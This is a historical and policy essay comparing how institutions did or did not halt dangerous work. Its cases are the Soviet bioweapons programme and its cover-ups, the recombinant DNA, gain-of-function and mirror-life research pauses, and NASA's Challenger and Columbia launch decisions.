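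*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains the Soviet decision to pursue biological weapons largely by the promise of new methods for altering genes, including the recombinant DNA methods that led Western biologists to call for a pause in 1974. Nixon gave up American biological weapons shortly before these methods arrived.

Soon after signing the treaty, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business. According to CISSM, Leitenberg's research centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat managed a top-secret programme, code-named Ferment, to apply genetic engineering to weapons. The defence, agriculture and health ministries also had their own facilities. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 sites altogether, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from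 Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a slightly higher total of five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover.

The size of the workforce is less certain. According to a review quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the programmes employed as many as 65,000 people from 1928 to 1992. It is unclear whether this is a peak or a total. Even if it is a total, the Soviet programme would have been an enormous undertaking to keep hidden. At least seven or eight of the plants existed mainly to start mass production if war approached, which made them easier to pass off as civilian factories in the meantime.

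The United States may have unintentionally encouraged the expansion. For some time after November 1969, a double agent working for the FBI and the US Army told Soviet intelligence that the Americans were secretly continuing their programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their 2012 history that this disinformation may have led the Soviet Union to produce much more anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In his testimony two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the disinformation had not affected the decision to break the treaty. The later conclusion seems more likely to be right about the decision as a whole, since Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American work and the Soviet programme kept growing for years regardless. However, the interviewees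 may not have known all of their superiors' reasons.

### The accident at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military biological plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the cover-up that followed. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept foreign investigators out of the city, which was a restricted military area. When Western newspapers reported the outbreak in early 1980, the Soviet news agency Tass replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying".

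American intelligence agencies soon concluded that the spores had probably come from a weapons plant. Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, doubted this. If the agencies were right, some victims should have caught anthrax from eating infected meat, and he found no sign of such cases. He also took part in investigations that discredited a separate American accusation, that Soviet allies were using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present the meat explanation at meetings in the United States, and in 1989 he told the Senate that the evidence supported it.

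Meselson changed his mind once he could investigate in Sverdlovsk, in 1992 and 1993. He and his colleagues reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the plant to the southern edge of the city, and that animals had died farther along the same line. The zone matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. In 1969 Meselson had helped persuade the American government to end its programme. Although he was well informed, Soviet officials were able to mislead him for much of the 1980s because they controlled the evidence.

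The accident was a clear warning, and at least one senior official seems to have tried to act on it. Boris Yeltsin, then the Communist Party chief in the region, later said that he had gone to see Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who telephoned the defence minister and ordered him to scrap the plant's production facilities. Yeltsin believed this had been done, but the military had moved the laboratories to another region and continued. Yeltsin had good reason to say he had been deceived, but Wampler and Blanton also report that the military built a new site at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan to replace the lost production, and that scientists there developed a more dangerous strain. Andropov did not command the armed forces, so his call was closer to pressure from one powerful official on another than to an order from a superior.

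### What Gorbachev knew and what his officials did

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the scale of the Soviet programme. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published internal Kremlin papers that show how Soviet officials reacted.

The foreign ministry cautiously tried to be more open. In January 1990 it sent fifteen people a draft resolution that proposed telling Western governments that an investigation into Sverdlovsk was under way, and exchanging some information with the United States. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, apologised for "unfortunate ambiguous wording" and withdrew it. Two officials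 on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff then complained that Karpov had no right to disclose such information.

South Africa's foreign ministry had also questioned a secret weapons programme less than two years earlier, and a new president soon took its side, but Karpov found no such support. Yazov's objection also shows that the earlier lies had become a reason to keep concealing the programme, since any honest statement would have exposed them.

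The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May 1990, according to Hoffman. Leitenberg dates it to mid-March, but Hoffman's date fits better with the Kremlin's response. On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, wrote to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about the programme at Gorbachev's request. Hoffman judges Zaikov's account very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another and to Gorbachev.

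Gorbachev was not simply a victim of these lies. Hoffman considers his earlier role unclear, but Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive programme while repeatedly denying it to President George Bush, the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher and the American secretary of state James Baker. Soviet leaders had discussed the programme since November 1986, when they considered destroying the stockpile but keeping the rest. Officials apparently did not begin destroying the stockpile until late 1989.

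CISSM's account of this period, in which others thwarted Gorbachev's attempts to end the programme, may be too generous to him. The 1986 proposal would have preserved the factories and laboratories needed to rebuild the stockpile. Between May 1990 and July 1991, Western leaders and officials asked the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times to close the programme, without success. But Gorbachev was also losing control of the country. Eastern Europe had broken away, several Soviet republics wanted independence, food was short in the cities, and he was relying increasingly on hardliners, including the programme's defenders.

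In July 1990 a group met in Zaikov's office to write the answer that Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, would give Baker. On 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." This official answer was a lie, although Shevardnadze's ministry had suggested a little honesty in January. After long negotiations, American and British experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

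### Yeltsin's decree and the closed laboratories

Yeltsin became leader of an independent Russia at the end of 1991. He admitted to Bush in February 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and that the Sverdlovsk deaths came from a military accident. On 11 April he issued a decree promising that Russia would obey the convention. In a newspaper interview the next month he complained that some of his experts "did everything possible to prevent me from learning the truth".

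Yeltsin also had a personal reason to speak. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that, in about a dozen articles over the previous year, the Russian press had alleged a cover-up at Sverdlovsk and asked what he had known. Soviet newspapers could not have printed such questions a few years earlier. The articles came too late to influence the choice made in 1971, but they suggest that public criticism could have some effect in Moscow once people were free to express it.

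According to Yeltsin, a special committee was set up under a decree banning the programme, and experts flew out and stopped the work. But in Leitenberg's account, Yeltsin apparently assumed that a decree would be enough. He left in place the officers who had run the programme, although he had promised to dismiss them and they had advised him in January to continue it. More scientists defected, and the United States and Britain concluded that the programme was still running in September 1992.

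That month the two governments pressed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement, which promised them access to the defence ministry's biological sites. Talks on how to carry it out began in 1993 and collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators, and Yeltsin for losing interest despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton.

The United States and the European Union paid to convert facilities belonging to Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry. The foreigners who came with the funding could see that staff there were doing legitimate research and commercial work, but the three main military laboratories remained closed to outsiders. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the defence ministry, still denied that an accident at the military plant had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths, although Russia's president had admitted it six years earlier.

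Nobody outside Russia knows for certain whether or when the programme fully ended. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about whether Russia dismantled the programme it inherited. In 2012 Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among the technologies Russia should develop. Leitenberg found the remark troubling, and the Russian government had not clarified it by 2014.

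The State Department (2025) again included Russia, alongside China, North Korea and Iran, in the section of its annual compliance report that covers the convention. One of its earlier reports found that Russia, China and North Korea had failed to meet their commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Russia rejects such findings. In April 2021 Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, dismissed that year's report as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Earlier Soviet denials turned out to be false, which lends weight to the American accusation but does not show what the closed laboratories do now. Russia could settle much of the dispute by opening them.

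### Why one programme ended

The simplest explanation for why the United States stopped and the Soviet Union did not is that the Americans thought they were giving up less. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, its defence secretary wanted only defensive research, and even the Joint Chiefs saw little use for most of the stockpiled toxins. Soviet commanders could not deliver biological weapons to the continental United States, but they had possible targets in Europe and China, and their scientists were promising better weapons. The American case is therefore a weaker test of whether an organisation can stop building a technology it still values. It still has some value as a test, because the programme had recently succeeded and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some of their options.

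Nixon also had advisers, DuBridge and Meselson, who could judge the weapons without relying on the army and had no careers in the programme to protect. Gorbachev and Yeltsin had to ask the military and the ministries, whose officials misled them. The United States had the same problem on a much smaller scale inside the CIA.

The Soviet programme is a hard case for the shared-capacity hypothesis. It had the discipline to run some 50 sites under civilian cover, move production after an accident and keep its story consistent for more than a decade, but it used that discipline to avoid stopping. The US Army at Fort Detrick used its discipline to destroy a stockpile several times over. In both countries, competence in carrying out orders helped with whichever task the people in charge had chosen.

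The American case supports the outside-authority hypothesis, since a presidential order ended a programme that had just reached maturity. The Soviet case supports it less well. A 1992 decree covered both Biopreparat and the military laboratories, yet only Biopreparat's sites admitted outsiders and demonstrably turned to other work. Biopreparat's managers had been offered foreign money if they converted, while the generals had little to gain from inspection and kept their jobs without it. The comparison is imperfect, because laboratories closed to inspectors may also have stopped offensive work, but it suggests that for a decree to work, the staff need something else to do and someone must be able to check that they have complied.

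The treaty did little to produce either outcome. Nixon had acted more than two years before anyone signed it, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start. No foreign inspectors verified that the United States had destroyed its weapons, so other governments had to judge from what the army chose to show them. Officials in Moscow who believed the Americans were cheating could not have checked, whereas inspectors in South Africa later could.

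Two countries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Military value, independent advice, public criticism, alternative work and openness all favoured stopping in the United States, and nearly all of them were weaker in the Soviet Union. The political systems also differed, which may explain several of the other differences. No Soviet leader with secure power ever publicly ordered the programme to close, so it is impossible to know whether the generals would have defied such an order. Brezhnev wanted the programme, Gorbachev wavered while his authority was collapsing, and Yeltsin issued a decree but left the same officers to carry it out.

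## How biologists paused recombinant DNA, gain-of-function and mirror-life research

Biologists have several times stopped experiments that they or their governments considered too dangerous. In 1974 they postponed some of the first work with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. From 2014 to 2017 the US government withheld funding from certain gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities. Since 2024 scientists who had hoped to build "mirror life" (organisms made from mirror images of the usual biological molecules) have given up the attempt.

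Rival laboratories, most of them in universities, were working on these technologies, and nobody commanded them all as Groves had commanded the Manhattan Project. The nearest thing to an overseer was whoever paid for the research, often the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical science.

### The letter of 1974

The first warnings about recombinant DNA came from scientists trained in microbiology, who were used to strict rules for handling infectious material. The president of the National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to investigate. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg brought seven scientists together at MIT in April 1974, and the group wrote an open letter that *Science* published on 26 July.

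In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that bacteria can copy. The pause was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and settle some questions about them, and the group wanted an international meeting early the next year to discuss the hazards. They admitted that they were judging potential risks with little experimental evidence, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen because of the pause.

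The eleven people who signed the request for a pause included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had recently developed the method and had as much to gain from it as anyone. The request had no legal force, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as universally observed and as the first voluntary one in the history of science. Nobody inspected laboratories for compliance. However, few laboratories could use the method yet, and a scientist who broke the pause would have gained little without publishing the results, which would have revealed the breach.

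The outside-authority hypothesis does not easily explain this, because the biologists stopped before any overseer told them to, though they may have expected the government to step in if they did nothing.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 people, scientists and some lawyers, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now complained that his colleagues were holding up research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". According to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, he later said he would rather eat grams of the engineered laboratory bacteria than let a neighbour's dog lick him.

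The participants agreed almost unanimously that every experiment needed containment to match its risk. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as a weakened organism that would die outside the laboratory. Most of the work could then resume. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that set a level of laboratory safety for each class of risk. NIH began to relax them in the late 1970s, as experiments continued without the feared accidents, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most recombinant DNA work.

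Critics of Asilomar have objected to how narrowly the scientists defined the problem more than to the rules they wrote. Campos says that technical discussion dominated and that there were no talks about who would be affected by the technology. Because the scientists defined the problem as containment, they were the obvious people to solve it. Campos also says that the meeting did not start on guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability, which suggests that the participants were not motivated by conscience alone. Berg later defended the agenda, arguing that the organisers had a few days to deal with an immediate safety problem and that the uses that troubled the critics, such as altering human genes, were still far off.

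Berg's reply is fair about the meeting itself. The narrow question also made the pause easier to end, because laboratories could meet a containment standard, while the argument over whether anyone should redesign living things could have gone on indefinitely. But the organisers also left deliberate misuse off the agenda, even though the Soviet Union was already setting up a secret programme to use the new genetic methods in weapons.

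### The funding pause of 2014

In 2012, bird flu researchers began a voluntary 60-day moratorium after two groups with NIH grants found evidence that someone could create a more transmissible form of the virus, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). They extended it to about a year and then went back to work.

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. It also asked scientists who already had grants for such work to pause. From the start, the government allowed exceptions for work it considered urgent for public health or national security. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said that it had at first covered 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them during the pause.

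Some of the other work may not have stopped either. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological security at King's College London, told Zadeh that "a whole bunch of things got published" as soon as NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, as if work had continued in the background. But the papers could also have come from the exempted projects, from experiments finished before October 2014, or from work that others had funded. The rules allowed all of these, because the government had stopped funding the research without banning it.

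After the pause, a committee at the health department reviewed proposals to create or use more dangerous versions of viruses that might cause a pandemic. It examined only three projects in its first four years. The committee saw only what the funding agencies sent it, and one of them, NIH, had both promoted this research and decided which proposals needed a second opinion. This was a milder form of the conflict of interest inside the Atomic Energy Commission. Outsiders could not tell whether the committee reviewed so few projects because scientists had stopped proposing such experiments or because the agencies were not referring them.

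### The order of 2025 and the policy of 2026

The government's broader 2024 rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that displaced them. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accuses the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. Trump directed agencies to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to suspend funding for research that might turn out to be dangerous. He gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

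The office missed that deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The new policy appeared nearly eleven months late, on 28 July 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The government had needed only a signature to stop the funding, but it took more than a year to decide exactly which research this covered.

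*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an organism spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Earlier federal rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). The new rules can apply to any organism, so laboratories cannot avoid them by working on an unlisted one, but scientists must make harder judgements about what their experiments might do.

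Applicants for funding must first state in writing whether their research is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function work, and their institution must certify the answer. A single independent body then reviews borderline proposals for the whole government. Each year it can also audit up to a quarter of the applications in which scientists said their work was not dangerous gain-of-function research, which addresses the main weakness of the old committee. Scientists whose work unexpectedly crosses the line must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who don't can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The law firm summary *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) adds that institutions could face claims for defrauding the government.

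Two large gaps remain. The prohibition does not cover privately funded research, and the government says extending it to such research would take a new law, although institutions that receive federal money must report any such work every year. The policy also does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new organisms, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

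The policy gave the government until October 2026 to set up the review body and agencies until November to issue guidance. Universities have until January 2027 to form their own review boards. Trump's suspension of the borderline research stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists.

### How researchers gave up mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness, as gloves do. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness in all of these molecules. Nobody has made one, and by most estimates the ability to do so is ten to thirty years away.

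In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were their favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. The foundation awarded nearly $4 million that year for work towards mirror cells, and funders in China and Europe supported related research.

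In 1992 chemists at Purdue University had already noted briefly that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but making such organisms seemed too distant a prospect for anyone to pursue the point. By 2019 the prospect was closer, and the people in the field had not noticed. Glass says the chemists did not know how far the biologists had got with building cells from scratch, and the biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. No specialist in immunology or infectious disease attended the Virginia meeting.

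The warning came from Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who was not trying to build a mirror cell. He studied the risks of biotechnology with money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope. They eventually brought in people working on mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared in the 2019 grants, and the group spent months trying to prove the fear wrong.

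In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues concluded that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. The bacteria could then spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections, with no way to remove them. Most of the 38 authors had at first been sceptical of these risks. They recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that governments stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

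Adamala and her colleagues had by then abandoned their own work on mirror cells, as Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times. They gave up a scientific ambition and possible grants, but stayed in their field. The recommendations left scientists free to make individual mirror molecules, which are useful in drugs, and to continue most research into synthetic cells of the ordinary handedness. In 2026 researchers at Adamala's university reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Redirecting the research was easy because the scientists already had work on ordinary synthetic cells. The drawback is that a method for building an ordinary cell from non-living parts could one day be used to build a mirror one.

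The conflict hypothesis fits the first half of this story well, since outsiders saw a danger that enthusiasts for a difficult project had missed. It does not fit the second half, when several of those enthusiasts examined the evidence, changed their minds and campaigned against their own idea. Glass told Ornes that he had started to feel ill as he realised where some twenty years of his work might lead.

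### What meetings, funders and governments have done since

Scientists met again at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the first meeting. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and, in September 2026, Singapore.

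The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy published its own refusal in November 2025. UKRI, Britain's main public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and in March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned of extraordinarily high risks, but no binding global prohibition exists. The American policy of July 2026 went furthest, because it counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and so bars federal money for it.

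Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror bacteria would thrive, because most of the food available has the wrong handedness and natural organisms would compete for the rest. He told Zadeh that he also worries about what else people might prevent by acting 25 years in advance. Other critics point out that some sugars on the surface of cells already occur in both forms and that immune systems can recognise both. Scientists could test part of this without building anything dangerous, by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, supports the warning but wants those experiments done, because the evidence about the immune system is less certain than the evidence about antibiotics.

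### Money, alternatives and checking

A funder's refusal matters most when the research is expensive and few others will pay for it, as is the case with mirror life for now. The scientists who warned about mirror life estimated that creating it within a decade would take as much money and effort as the Human Genome Project, which the Congressional Research Service puts at almost $3.8 billion over some 13 years. Only a government or a very rich private backer could fund that. The cost will fall as chemists find cheaper ways to make large mirror molecules. Gain-of-function experiments cost far less, so a laboratory that loses its federal grant can more easily find another sponsor or move abroad. Recombinant DNA research was also cheap, but the 1974 pause did not depend on withholding funding.

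The three fields also differed in how much had already been invested. The 2014 pause interrupted laboratories that had grants, trained staff and experiments under way, and it was their researchers who obtained exemptions. The main American investment in mirror life was $4 million, and planning was still at an early stage. The scientists of 1974 had a working method, but the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) acknowledged that it had no practical application.

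Recombinant DNA was the hardest of the three to replace. Biologists had no comparable way to move genes between organisms and expected the method to transform their subject, so a pause was never likely to become a halt. Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that it shows which natural viruses could start a pandemic, while critics think safer methods could provide most of the useful information. Chemists can already make the medically useful molecules of mirror life without a living cell. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped write the warning, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that the other motive for making a mirror organism is "just that it's a challenge".

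Nobody has had a good way to check any of these pauses. Inspectors in South Africa could trace uranium through an enrichment plant's records, but an ordinary biology laboratory keeps no comparable records. American officials can audit grant applications, but only those for federal money. Two of the scientists behind the mirror-life warning wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. That is probably right, since the field is small and its members know one another. Yet a summary of *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, mentions laboratories that have stated the goal of building a mirror cell and warns that some scientists may go ahead regardless. RAND's researchers expect few reliable early signs if they do. Adamala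 and colleagues suggested monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks of mirror cells.

### Whether the pauses were easy because little had been built

The three cases fit Collingridge's argument that a technology is easiest to control early. Scientists halted mirror-life research the most completely, and it was the field in which they had built the least. In 1974, recombinant DNA researchers had a new method but no products, and they agreed to wait seven months for a meeting. In 2014, the government stopped gain-of-function projects that were already under way, then exempted nearly half of them.

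But research does not get paused just because it is at an early stage. Mirror life was at a much earlier stage in 1992, when the chemists at Purdue raised the same concern to no effect. Scientists later spent five years of public money on the idea before they gave it up. By 2024, the danger had become plausible enough for busy people to study it, and the investment was still small. Such a period may be short, and the researchers closest to the work did not recognise it on their own.

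The recombinant DNA pause was also a bigger commitment than its length suggests. The scientists who agreed to it were competing for discoveries they expected to be important, and they could not know in July 1974 that the delay would be short. The letter helped by naming the experiments to avoid and promising a meeting. Scientists could comply without giving up their careers, and they had reason to think their rivals were waiting too.

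None of this is strong evidence about whether biologists could stop something valuable and well advanced. Mirror-life research may soon provide a better test. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has spent a decade working towards a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Zhu distinguishes this sharply from making a living organism and argues that it could produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry does. Adamala would draw the line at the ribosome, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Glass told Zadeh that a mirror ribosome would change the estimate of ten to thirty years. Zhu's laboratory has already invested heavily in the work, the alternatives may be worse, and scientists who agree that nobody should create mirror life disagree about whether Zhu should stop.

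## Launch decisions at NASA and submarine safety in the US Navy

NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and all seven people aboard each. Engineers had asked managers to delay Challenger's launch until the weather was warmer, and to get photographs of Columbia's wing during its flight. Neither request threatened the shuttle programme, which almost everyone at NASA wanted to continue. The US Navy, whose nuclear submarines are also complex and leave little room for error, gives more power to the people who make such requests.

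### The evening before Challenger's launch

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Since December 1982 NASA had listed the seal as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, after hot gas damaged a backup ring, Marshall put a constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, then waived the constraint six times in a row.

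NASA found it easy to postpone a launch for a familiar reason. On 27 January 1986 it called off Challenger's launch because of crosswinds and tried again the next morning. The forecast of 26°F (−3°C) for the new launch time worried Thiokol's engineers, and Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site in Florida, arranged a teleconference with NASA. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructs the discussion from testimony.

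Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. That was the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, in January 1985, gas had leaked past the first ring in both boosters and turned the grease behind it black.

Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, explained why cold might make this worse. When a booster ignites, the joint opens slightly and the ring has to move to fill the gap. Cold rubber is harder and cold grease is thicker, so the ring moves more slowly. Thiokol had good reason to expect a seal in the first 170 milliseconds, but much less reason to expect one in the next 160. If the first ring sealed late, the second might also fail to seal.

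The evidence was limited. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that much more gas had leaked on the colder flight, but he could not quantify the effect. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying to get better data since October.

Mulloy argued that the second ring would still work, and cited two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. Witnesses remembered him asking whether the company wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy accepted that he might have used some of those words, but said people had taken them out of context. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

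Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Thompson drew a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease, but both gave up when they saw they were persuading nobody. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend the launch. They relied partly on tests in which a ring had sealed even with a piece an eighth of an inch deep cut out, but they had no new evidence about the cold. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

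Lund later told the commission that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". This reversal probably decided the outcome, because Thiokol had too little data to prove either that the launch was safe or that it was dangerous.

The people with the authority to stop the launch never heard about the argument. At about 11.30 that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He did not mention the O-rings. NASA's written launch criteria covered the weather at sea but not the temperature of the joints, and Mulloy thought the matter had been settled at his level. Nobody told Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, or Gene Thomas, the launch director, either.

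Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known. That is easy to say after an accident, but it is plausible because earlier the same evening Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, a delay NASA could easily have accepted. Moore and Aldrich had the power that the outside-authority hypothesis relies on, and probably the willingness to use it, but they depended on Marshall to tell them there was a problem.

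Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, when gas escaped through a joint in the right booster.

### Habit or pressure

The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to the "normalisation of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history, summarises this as people gradually redefining the abnormal as normal. Vaughan also wrote most of the chapter in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) that compares the two accidents.

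According to that chapter, the boosters' designers had not expected gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, engineers studied the damage and decided the joint could tolerate it, and the shuttle flew again. The engineers then took further damage as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. Each safe return widened the range of damage they considered normal, and flights without damage in between hid the trend. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, compared this to Russian roulette. The chapter rejects the comparison because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's managers believed each launch was safe.

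In a rival account, managers understood the danger and gave in to pressure to launch. The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that the country's reliance on the shuttle had put NASA under relentless pressure to fly more often. Boisjoly thought Thiokol's managers were under a lot of pressure that night, though Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

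Vaughan's account fits Marshall's managers better. They gave technical reasons in front of many colleagues, and Hardy promised not to overrule Thiokol. Even Mulloy's call to Aldrich looks like rule-following, since the rules told him to discuss the weather at sea and, as he read them, did not require him to pass on a problem his own level had resolved. (The commission was less charitable and criticised Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems to itself.)

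Pressure better explains why Thiokol changed its mind in half an hour, just after NASA, its customer, had attacked its advice against launching. But the managers could give in without believing that they were risking seven lives, because years of flying with damaged O-rings had made the damage look survivable. The testimony offers little support for the strongest version of the rival account, in which they knew the launch might well kill the crew and went ahead anyway.

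### Columbia and the foam

NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly again for 32 months. It also created a safety office at its headquarters, but did not give it the direct authority over safety that the commission had recommended. The safety staff at each space centre still got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

NASA already knew about the next problem that proved fatal, which was insulating foam coming off the shuttle's large external fuel tank during launch. The original specifications did not allow this, because the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. After Columbia's first flight in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. By 2003 NASA had images from 79 missions, and they showed foam coming off on 65. Engineers and managers had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

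In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the tank near a strut attaching it to the shuttle, and dented a booster. NASA had classified every earlier foam loss it knew of from that spot as an anomaly, which someone had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers gave the loss a lower status and eventually let two more missions fly before the explanation was due. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board linked this partly to a deadline for delivering a section of the International Space Station.

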